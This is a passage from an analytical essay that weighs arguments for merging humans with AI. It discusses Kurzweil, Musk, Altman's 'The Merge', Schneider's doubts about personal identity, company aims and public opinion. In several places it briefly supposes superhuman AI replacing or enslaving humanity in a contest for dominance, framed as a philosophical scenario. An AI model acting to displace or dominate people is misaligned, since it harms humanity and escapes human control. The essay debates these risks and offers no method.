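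An argument from growth alone may even favor succession over merging. Living neurons would limit how fast a merged mind could think, and a machine without them wouldn't have that limit. If the aim is as much intelligence as possible, as soon as possible, there is no obvious reason to include people.

Kurzweil's answer in the 2001 essay is that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human" because it derives entirely from a civilization of humans and machines. Four years later he put it more strongly: "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological." His remarks on machines that use language in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) suggest he still thinks so.

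But having human makers isn't enough to make something human in a sense that matters here. An AI that killed everyone would also derive entirely from human civilization, and nobody would say that humans had survived as the AI. Kurzweil has a better standard, because he also expects machines to match and then exceed the best human traits, including creativity and emotional understanding. People value those traits, but we would have to examine a particular machine to know whether it has them, whatever its origin.

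His answer also implies that humans share in the growth of intelligence whether or not anyone merges, because it counts machines that have never been connected to a brain as human. By that standard, safe AI with nobody merged would be a complete success, and so might machines replacing humans. Kurzweil plainly wants more than that, including for people now alive to live much longer and think much more. He also wrote in 2005 that the Singularity doesn't imply the end of biological intelligence. These are good goals, but they come from caring about people and don't follow from growth in computing power.

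He could add that growth gives nobody a reason to get rid of humans. By his own account, looking after unenhanced people would take only a trivial part of the available intellect, so the machines would gain almost nothing by replacing them. That seems right if the machines cooperate, but in the competition Page described, a rival might take even that trivial part, because any machine that left it alone would fall slightly behind.

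Kurzweil's best reason for requiring humans is their conscious experience. He believes things matter only through their effect on conscious beings, and people are much surer that humans are conscious than that machines are. In 2001 he wrote that no objective test can settle whether something is conscious. He expected people to accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines would be intelligent enough to convince them, but he called this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument.

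Experts still disagree in late 2026 about AI consciousness. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that AI systems will be serious candidates for consciousness "relatively soon". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has written that they don't feel, experience or suffer. If Suleyman is right and AI systems never become conscious, succession would leave a world of brilliant machines with no one to enjoy anything they did. By Kurzweil's own values, that would be about as bad as a future without suffering could be. Ensuring that humans survive guards against this mistake, whether or not they merge with AI.

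Sam Altman has presented merging with AI as the way for humans to avoid being succeeded by it. In his 2017 essay, quoted by Torres, he wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Merging avoids succession only if the people who merge still exist afterward.

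### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with AI might not survive. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she describes two ways that enhancing a person's brain could kill them.

If computer chips can't be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves as before but feels nothing. Tegmark makes a similar point about uploading in Axios' *Life's third act* (2017), where he asks whether becoming an unconscious robot wouldn't be suicide from the person's own point of view, even if their friends never noticed.

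Schneider's other danger is that the enhanced being might be somebody else, even if chips can be conscious. Whether a person survives an enhancement depends on which of their properties are essential, meaning properties they must have for as long as they exist. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about which properties those are.

Schneider describes several views of what a person is. On the psychological continuity view, a person is essentially their memories and overall psychological makeup, which could in principle continue in silicon. Brain-based materialists hold that a person is essentially a material brain and body, so thought can't move to another material. Others believe there is no self, only a bundle of impressions, so nobody's survival could be in question.

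In *The Future of the Mind*, a 2019 talk, Schneider describes someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, years later adds another to connect with the internet, and keeps going. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. She doesn't name a point, and there may not be a sharp one. The danger can still be real, just as men go bald even though nobody can say which lost hair makes them bald.

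Futurism's *You could augment your intelligence with chips* reports that she wrote in the Financial Times that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind". Her warning applies much better to radical enhancement, such as extra cortical layers that did most of a person's thinking, than to the devices people have now. Noland Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor without changing his memories or character, so he is plainly the same man.

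### Kurzweil's pattern and the problem of duplicates

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern. In *Who am I?* (2002) he reasons that he can't be the particular matter in his body, because his body keeps replacing it. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for hours even though the water changes every millisecond.

He exaggerates how much of the matter changes. Ten years later he wrote that people are "completely replaced in a matter of months". Biologists have used carbon-14 released by nuclear tests to date human neurons, and found that the DNA in the neurons of the cortex is about as old as the person. Still, much of the rest of a neuron is replaced, and hardly anyone believes that people survive because of a few old atoms in their DNA. The argument works against the view that a person is a fixed collection of particles, but not against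 a materialist who says that a person is a living brain, which can renew its own molecules but couldn't turn into silicon and still exist.

Duplicates pose a greater difficulty for the pattern view, as Kurzweil himself pointed out. Suppose someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a perfect copy. In the morning, they tell him that he now has a more durable body and that they no longer need the old one. He would object, because although the copy has his pattern, he is still in the old body and might never have known about the copy if they hadn't told him.

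Schneider takes her example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment, pays a company to move his mind into an android. He goes into the scanner looking forward to his new life, but he comes out in the same body and is still going to die. The android has his memories and will get his legal identity and possessions. Both of them feel continuous with the man who went into the scanner, but they are two people, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

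Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, holds that a person is like a message, which remains one message however many copies are printed. Both copies would be Jake at first, and destroying one immediately would kill nobody, because the other could still do everything Jake might have done. Moravec accepts this conclusion, which everyone else tries to avoid. After a year apart, the copies would have become different people, and destroying either would be murder. Moravec attributes the fear that the man in the scanner would feel to an evolutionary past in which each person had only one copy. This view is consistent, but few people in Jake's position would find it comforting.

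Kurzweil's solution is to replace the brain gradually. In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from *How to Create a Mind*, he starts with a small implant like those that already help people with Parkinson's disease or deafness. Nobody thinks those patients have become different people. He then imagines replacing one part after another until no biological tissue is left in the brain. Each operation preserves the brain's patterns and connections, and at no point does a second person exist.

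Moravec had imagined a similar operation in more detail. A robot surgeon studies a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that imitates them and connects it to the rest of the brain. The patient is awake and holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump.

Kurzweil noticed early on that gradual replacement leads back to the problem of duplicates. His argument in 2002 went roughly like this:

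1. A copy of me isn't me, even if it has my pattern.
2. So if someone copies me and destroys the original, I die.
3. Gradual replacement ends in the same way, with my pattern in new material and no original.
4. So gradual replacement also kills me.
5. But my body is always replacing its own material.
6. So someone else who is very similar to me must keep taking my place.

He left the question open in 2002. By 2012 he had decided that the person survives gradual replacement and that the scanned copy is someone else, even though the two results are equivalent. He can defend this by denying that 4 follows from 3, because two different processes can produce identical things. If a family replaces one brick of its house every week until none of the old bricks are left, most people would say it still lives in the same house. They would say it had moved if it built an exact replica next door and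 knocked the old house down.

Rejecting this step seems right, but it means that a pattern isn't enough for survival. The pattern also has to continue without a break, so a person can't survive by having their brain scanned and a copy started. Schneider considers almost the same amendment, that a person needs both a pattern and a continuous path through space and time. On that view, the real Jake is the man who climbs out of the scanner. The duplicate objection is therefore much stronger against Moravec's view than against the one Kurzweil eventually adopted.

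| What a person is | Replacing the brain bit by bit | Scanning the brain and starting a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern (Moravec) | The person survives | The copy is the same person, until the two diverge |
| A pattern that continues without a break (Kurzweil in 2012) | The person survives | The copy is someone else |
| A living brain and body (brain-based materialism) | The person dies | The copy is someone else |
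| Nothing, because there is no self | Nobody was there to survive | Nobody was there to survive |

### When the pattern itself changes

All these thought experiments change the material and keep the pattern more or less fixed, whereas merger is supposed to change the pattern. Kurzweil describes a person as a pattern that "changes slowly but has stability and continuity", but his dates leave little room for slow change. If the link to the cloud arrives in 2035 and the millionfold expansion is complete by 2045, a person's intelligence has to double every six months for ten years.

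The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that helps here. Two stages of a life are *connected* if they share memories, intentions and traits directly. They are *continuous* if a chain of overlapping connections joins them, even when the two ends have little in common. Suppose that a person keeps a fraction *k* of their distinctive memories and traits each year, and that the losses fall at random. After *n* years, the fraction left is

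*k*^*n*.

If *k* is 95 percent, about 36 percent is left after 20 years. If merger lowered *k* to 70 percent, less than a tenth of a percent would be left. These numbers are invented, but they show how each year's version can closely resemble the one before while almost nothing of the original remains. Parfit thought that connections between earlier and later selves matter more than identity, and these connections come in degrees. On his view, there may be no deep answer to whether the merged being is "really" the same person, but people could still lose most of what they care about in surviving.

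Kurzweil could reply that new layers would add to a mind without erasing anything, as learning a second language doesn't remove the first. Growing up may be his best precedent. An adult knows far more than a four-year-old and remembers very little of being one, yet nearly everyone believes the child survived. But a child grows up with a single brain, while a merging adult would be adding layers made by a company. The adult might survive the change as the child does, or their old self might become a small store of memories that the new self rarely used.

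How the artificial part develops also matters. According to *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide*, Schneider has used a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan in which everyone receives an implant at birth, called the jewel. It learns to imitate the thoughts and behavior of the brain beside it perfectly, and people eventually have their brains removed and leave the jewel in control. To friends, this would look just like gradual replacement. But the jewel never took over any of the brain's work while the brain was alive. It is a duplicate, so even by Kurzweil's standard of 2012, the person dies with the brain. An AI layer trained to predict its user could be the same kind of duplicate.

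The question would become practical when the first merged people grew old. Suppose someone's biological brain dies after the artificial layers have done nearly all the thinking for years. If the layers had grown into the person's mind, Kurzweil could say the person had lost about a millionth of themselves. A materialist who thinks a person is their biological brain would say the person was dead. Courts would have to decide whether the person had died before anyone could inherit their estate.

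People might also merge with one another. Machines can join together and separate again, and Kurzweil joked in 2005 that humans do this only briefly and unreliably, by falling in love. Moravec expected people to trade memories and skills until most of what they remembered had happened to someone else. "The very concept of you will become fuzzy," he wrote, as larger, communal egos took over. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) warns that nearly everyone in the debate assumes merger will increase the number of minds, when it might combine many people into a few. If a billion people became one being, Kurzweil could count an enormous growth in intelligence, but it would be hard to say who had shared in it. Musk would have to decide whether humanity had survived if only one being remained.

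### If Schneider is right

The argument for merging as a defense would almost completely fail if radical enhancement ended the person. Musk wants people to merge so that AI won't replace them. If Schneider is right, people who agreed to merge would still be replaced, by something that kept their names.

People could try to stay safe by merging only a little, but nobody knows how much a person can merge and remain themselves. A standalone AI wouldn't have that limit, so as AI improved, people might have to choose between remaining themselves and keeping up. Merger would then protect them only if AI stopped improving at a level that modestly enhanced humans could match.

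A few people might still choose to merge for the sake of others, as soldiers risk their lives for people at home. This could be brave and even rational. But everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of powerful new beings who used to be their friends. This isn't what Musk promised, though it may be better than depending on an AI.

The progress argument could survive in a harsher form. Schneider points out that someone who doesn't believe in selves might value adding more superintelligence to the universe and want to leave a superintelligent "successor". That would largely satisfy Page and Moravec, since the growth would still happen. But Kurzweil promises the people who merge longer lives, wider experience and new kinds of thought, which they can't enjoy if they cease to exist. If Schneider is right, Kurzweil's merger is a gentler form of succession that replaces each person with an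 heir who remembers being them.

No experiment could settle whether a person survives merging with AI. The merged being would remember the earlier life and report that the procedure had gone well, whether or not the person had survived. If the person had not, nobody would be left who could contradict the report. Kurzweil said in 2001 that a copy of him would tell people where he grew up and add that the technology really worked.

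It would help if people could try merging and then reverse it. In the same essay, Kurzweil wrote that reversal would be easy because the nanobots could all leave the brain on command. That may be true after a week, but after twenty years of thinking mostly with artificial layers, a person who had them removed would lose nearly everything they had learned and become in that time. By Schneider's reasoning, reversal might kill them, just as merging might.

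## Whether the two arguments can be held together

Some people make both arguments. Sam Altman did so in his 2017 essay "The Merge", when he was running the startup investor Y Combinator and co-chairing OpenAI. He describes merger as already under way and as humanity's best chance of avoiding a conflict with AI.

### Altman's essay claim by claim

Altman starts with a popular topic in Silicon Valley: the year in which humans and machines will merge or, if they don't, the year in which AI or a genetically enhanced species will surpass humans. Most guesses, he says, fall between 2025 and 2075. So from the first sentence, merger is only one of the possible outcomes. His main claims are:

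| Claim | Argument it belongs to |
|---|---|
| The merge has already started and will be gradual | Progress |
| People and AI are evolving together, and this "probably cannot be stopped" | Progress, though the defense argument also assumes that nobody will stop AI |
| Superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen unless humanity destroys itself | Both |
| A merge is "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate will fight | Defense |
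| Humans can start digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully | Defense |
| It will probably happen sooner than most people think, because hardware is improving exponentially | Progress |
| The world needs to coordinate and should start now | Defense |

As evidence that the merge has started, Altman says that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. This is only screen use, the loosest grade of merger. It is also an odd example for someone who wants merger as a defense, since the software he describes is already steering people. He says he was getting "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist. If this is how the merge begins, a closer connection could easily make the steering worse.

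Altman describes a feedback loop that "probably cannot be stopped", in which AI changes people, people improve the AI, and the AI helps them design better chips to run it on. He thinks so because scientific advances, in his view, eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. Human reproductive cloning is an awkward case for this principle, but the word "eventually" means that almost no counterexample can refute it. That also makes the principle nearly useless for planning, since an advance that arrives in 300 years would still fit.

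Merger isn't on his list of things that are going to happen. Brain-machine interfaces are, but people could have those without merging.

Altman calls merger the best case because he expects two species to fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he wants humans and AI to form one team. He had put it more bluntly in a 2016 New Yorker interview, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, saying that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us."

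But belonging to one species has never stopped humans from fighting each other for dominance. Altman seems to see this, because he asks for a team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". That condition would prevent the conflict even without a merger.

The request for worldwide coordination also seems at odds with the claim that the process can't be stopped. The two are compatible if Altman wants governments to agree on how people merge, not on whether they do. No government could have stopped air travel in the 1940s, but many agreed on rules for it. Still, if the world could coordinate on something as personal as connecting brains to computers, it might also be able to slow down a few companies with enormous data centers. Altman doesn't discuss this possibility in the essay. He backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026, so he presumably now thinks people have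 some control over the pace.

### Inevitable or necessary

The obvious objection to holding both arguments is that they rest on incompatible assumptions about whether merger depends on people's choices. Urging people to merge is pointless if it will happen regardless of what anyone does, and merger isn't inevitable if it will happen only when enough people choose it.

Ancient philosophers debated a similar puzzle, the "idle argument": if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. According to Cicero, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the two events could be fated together, since you will recover because you will call the doctor. Someone who believes merger is inevitable could likewise say that it will happen because people will realize they need it, and that urging them will help them realize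 it.

The two arguments are consistent if people merge because the defense argument has convinced them, but then the forecast that everyone will merge can't be a reason to do so. The forecast can be no more certain than the prediction that the defense argument will convince people. It would be circular to tell a doubter that they may as well merge because everyone is going to.

Someone could also believe that merger is inevitable in the long run and still want to hurry it. On this view, merger is necessary as a defense but must happen soon enough to work as one, which its long-run inevitability does not guarantee.

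Altman's essay makes most sense as a third position:

1. Superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first.
2. A successful merger won't follow automatically.
3. Without one, humans and AI will fight for dominance, or AI will simply replace humans.
4. Merger is better than either.
5. So people should work out how to merge well, and soon.

The combined argument is consistent because it treats only AI as inevitable and leaves merger as a choice. It keeps Kurzweil's exponential growth in computing but applies it only to AI, where his forecasts have been most accurate. It drops his claim that merger is the next stage of evolution, and it doesn't need his premise that growth in intelligence is good. It keeps almost all of the defense argument, leaving out Musk's explanation that slow communication is what separates people from AI. The result is the defense argument with one of Kurzweil's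 forecasts added. A person who accepts it can also look forward to merging, but the argument doesn't require them to.

The third premise is the weak one because it leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI stays separate from people and does what they want. The phrase "best-case scenario" makes this omission easy to miss. Calling an outcome the best case compares it with others by how good it is, but people deciding what to do also need to know how likely each outcome is.

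Let *a* be the chance that AI serves people if nobody merges, and *b* the chance that the AI part of merged people serves them. Let *s* be the chance that the rest of merger goes well: the link arrives in time, nobody else takes control of it, and the people who merge survive as themselves. If the two good outcomes are equally good, merger is the better bet only if

*b* × *s* > *a*.

If *a* were 50 percent and *s* were 80 percent, for example, *b* would have to be above 62.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but because merger adds ways to fail, it is worth choosing as a defense only if it makes alignment noticeably more likely.

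Kurzweil could use the progress argument to reply that a successful merger would be so much better than safe AI without one that it would be worth a lower chance of success. But this reply depends on his belief that growth in human intelligence is very valuable, and someone who only wants protection has no reason to take the extra risk.

People could also make AI safe first and decide about merger afterward. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) recommends something close to this. It suggests solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Merger isn't one of these steps, though Altman still writes that "the merge happens slowly". He now lists high-bandwidth brain interfaces among the marvels that 2035 might bring. He thinks many people will live much as before, and at least some will probably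 decide to "plug in".

In eight years, Altman went from presenting merger as humanity's best hope to presenting it as something that some people might like to try. He doesn't explain the change or withdraw the earlier argument. He has, however, become more optimistic about AI. In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive" for the world, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. If he is right about AI's effect on the world, people have much less need to merge with it as a defense.

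### How advocates borrow from each other

Kurzweil and Musk also use parts of each other's arguments. When Kurzweil predicts that AI will become an extension of people rather than a competitor, he promises the end to rivalry that Musk hopes for. He can also sound threatening, and Torres quotes him as warning that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". The warning is hard to reconcile with his 2005 picture of superhuman intelligences looking after unenhanced people like devoted servants, unless he only means that people who refuse the upgrades will die at the usual age.

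*Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reports Musk as saying that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". An implant could do that without protecting anyone from AI, because someone with the best memory and fastest reactions of any human might still be hopelessly behind a machine. But the promise helps Musk because few healthy people would have brain surgery to guard against a danger they can't see.

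The policy writer Dean Ball combined the arguments more fully in early 2024, in the Hyperdimensional essay that calls for a faster fusion of humans and machines. Ball expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred-person one, and so on. These systems would deal with one another in ways their owners couldn't follow in detail. His main worry is that people will lose track of what is happening, rather than that AI will try to harm them, and he thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up.

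Ball also sees merger as a possible next stage of human evolution, and his precedent, writing, is better than Kurzweil's extra neocortex. Before writing, people could not record their thoughts, so they must have struggled to build long chains of reasoning. Writing therefore changed how people could think as well as what they could remember. It did so through culture, within the last few thousand years, and without any change in brain size.

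But writing did all this from outside the skull, and Ball accepts that a breakthrough in user interfaces might be enough. Most of the devices he discusses are wearable, such as earbuds that could detect the brain's electrical activity. He expects such technology to reach ordinary consumers eventually, but admits that nobody knows whether it will let people keep pace with AI. These claims are compatible, partly because he uses "merge" for some very loose connections.

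One of Ball's hopes could work against the others. He suggests that a closer link would give AI access to tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. Sharing that sense with an AI would make the AI more useful, but it would also give the hospital one less reason to need the nurse.

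### How the companies describe their aims

Neuralink has talked about medicine from the beginning, but the aim that comes after medicine has changed. Contrary Research describes its mission at its 2017 launch as treating neurological disorders, with enhancing human cognition as a long-term goal. In 2019 Musk said that the company would ultimately secure humanity's future relative to AI. Two other statements from the company do not mention a danger. When Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, it promised future devices that would "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence", according to MedTech Dive. The profile in Austin Chamber's *Neuralink* says that the technology will restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs and "unlock new dimensions of human potential".

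Musk's descriptions have also become more medical, at least some of the time. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports his plans for two implants, Telepathy for paralysis and Blindsight for blindness, and his hope that later technology will help people walk and use their hands again. But as recently as August 2024, he told Lex Fridman that faster human output could help align AI with human will, so his emphasis has probably changed more than his views.

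Merge Labs says it wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". This could be Kurzweil's language, apart from "agency", which might hint at control. Co-founder Alex Blania does connect the project with the arrival of very capable AI, and told Core Memory that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself". But he argued that it would make AI meaningful to people by helping them imagine and understand more, not that it would protect them.

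OpenAI gave product reasons for investing in Merge Labs in January 2026. It wrote that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain-computer interfaces will let anyone interact with AI seamlessly. It did not mention conflict between species, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "The Merge."

In July 2026, Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to join Conduit, a smaller startup trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that AI will be "a natural, joyful extension of you" rather than a brilliant coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with". She treats falling behind AI, which Musk fears, as an inconvenience that a good product would remove.

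This change in tone has ordinary explanations. The FDA will judge Neuralink's implant by what it does for patients, and a clinical trial can't measure protection from a future superintelligence. Patients are also entitled to a device designed around their needs. And OpenAI would have trouble selling AI to the public while advertising a brain implant as protection against it.

The people making the arguments also have money at stake. Musk owns both a company that builds the AI he warns about and one, Neuralink, that sells a possible defense. Neuralink's valuation more than doubled in the two years before its June 2025 funding round, according to pharmaphorum's *Neuralink raises $650m to widen use of brain implants*. Altman's position is similar. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats a report that he wasn't investing in Merge Labs himself, but OpenAI was the largest investor in a funding round that valued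 the startup at $850 million, as AINews relays in *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces*. On the progress side, Kurzweil advises Subsense, which wants to sell its device for medical uses first and then to consumers, according to Oreskovic.

None of this shows that they are insincere. Musk was warning about AI before he founded Neuralink, Altman wrote his essay more than eight years before Merge Labs appeared, and Kurzweil's forecasts are older. But all three have reasons to describe merger as coming soon, and investors would be less interested in a device that people might not need until 2070.

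### A few people's choice

The philosopher Émile Torres rejects both arguments. In The Nation in July 2026, Torres complained that people in the technology industry want to move the whole species into a digital era "whether you and I want this or not". The progress argument makes merger sound like a fact of history, and the defense argument makes it sound like the only escape from a danger, so both leave most people with nothing to decide. Torres says people can still stop the process, and calls for boycotts, protests and regulation of AI companies.

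Torres agrees with Altman that a loose kind of merging has begun, and sees it as preparation for a fuller merger. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce a whole assignment, about two-thirds raised their hands. Torres suggests that students who rely on AI this heavily might experience suddenly losing it as something like reversible brain damage. The show of hands is weak evidence of how common this is, since hundreds of students could know of the same few cases. And a student who has a chatbot write a whole essay has delegated the thinking, which is nearly the opposite of thinking together with the AI.

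Torres also reads Altman more harshly than the criticism requires. Altman's 2016 remark about enslavement concerned a conflict between humans and AI in a world without a merge. Torres presents this as Altman's prediction that merged elites will survive while AI enslaves and then eliminates everybody else, and calls it Altman's "best-case scenario". But Altman's essay asks for a team that cares about everyone's well-being, though that may be unrealistic.

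The main complaint holds despite these errors. Torres also isn't alone in worrying about who would benefit. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) lists inequality and autonomy among the problems that implants for healthy people would raise.

Advocates' best answer is that merging should be voluntary and cheap. Ball calls it "an intensely personal matter" and thinks individuals have a right to decide. Altman now expects many people to keep living much as they do today. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that the company wants as many people as possible to be able to use its technology. If all three get what they want, nobody will have to merge, and few who want to will be shut out.

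Ball himself points out the weakness in this answer. Merged people are likely to outcompete everyone else, "perhaps comically so", and he isn't sure that opting out will be possible. Smartphones already pose a milder version of the problem. No law requires anyone to own one, but life without one has become steadily more awkward as banking, work and parking have come to depend on them. Ball usually distrusts regulation, but he concludes that governments will eventually have to protect people who decline to merge. They could forbid employers from requiring implants, for instance, though a government that did so might worry about its country falling behind one without such a ban.

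The answer also covers only the choice to merge, not the earlier choice to build superhuman AI. People may be free to decide whether to merge, but they feel pressure to do so only because a few companies are building superhuman AI, and hardly anyone outside those companies had a say in that. In 2017, Altman would have replied that somebody was going to build it anyway. One company can reasonably say this about itself, but it is a much worse excuse for all the leading companies together, since they are the ones building it.

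### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most Americans don't want a brain implant to make them smarter. In the Pew survey that found most people expected brain chips to be bad for society, 78 percent said they wouldn't want one themselves, and about 20 percent said they would. Pew conducted the survey in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release and more than two years before Noland Arbaugh's operation, so opinions may have changed since.

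More recently, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 500 American consumers and found that 39 percent were interested in noninvasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026). On a separate question, 29 percent said they would use devices controlled by thought. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Interest in a headband also doesn't mean someone would buy one, let alone agree to surgery. Still, the figures suggest that Merge Labs, Subsense and Conduit are right to try to avoid opening people's skulls.

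People are reluctant to merge with AI even though many are concerned about it. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Many of them evidently share Musk's fear but would rather change what the companies do than alter their own brains.
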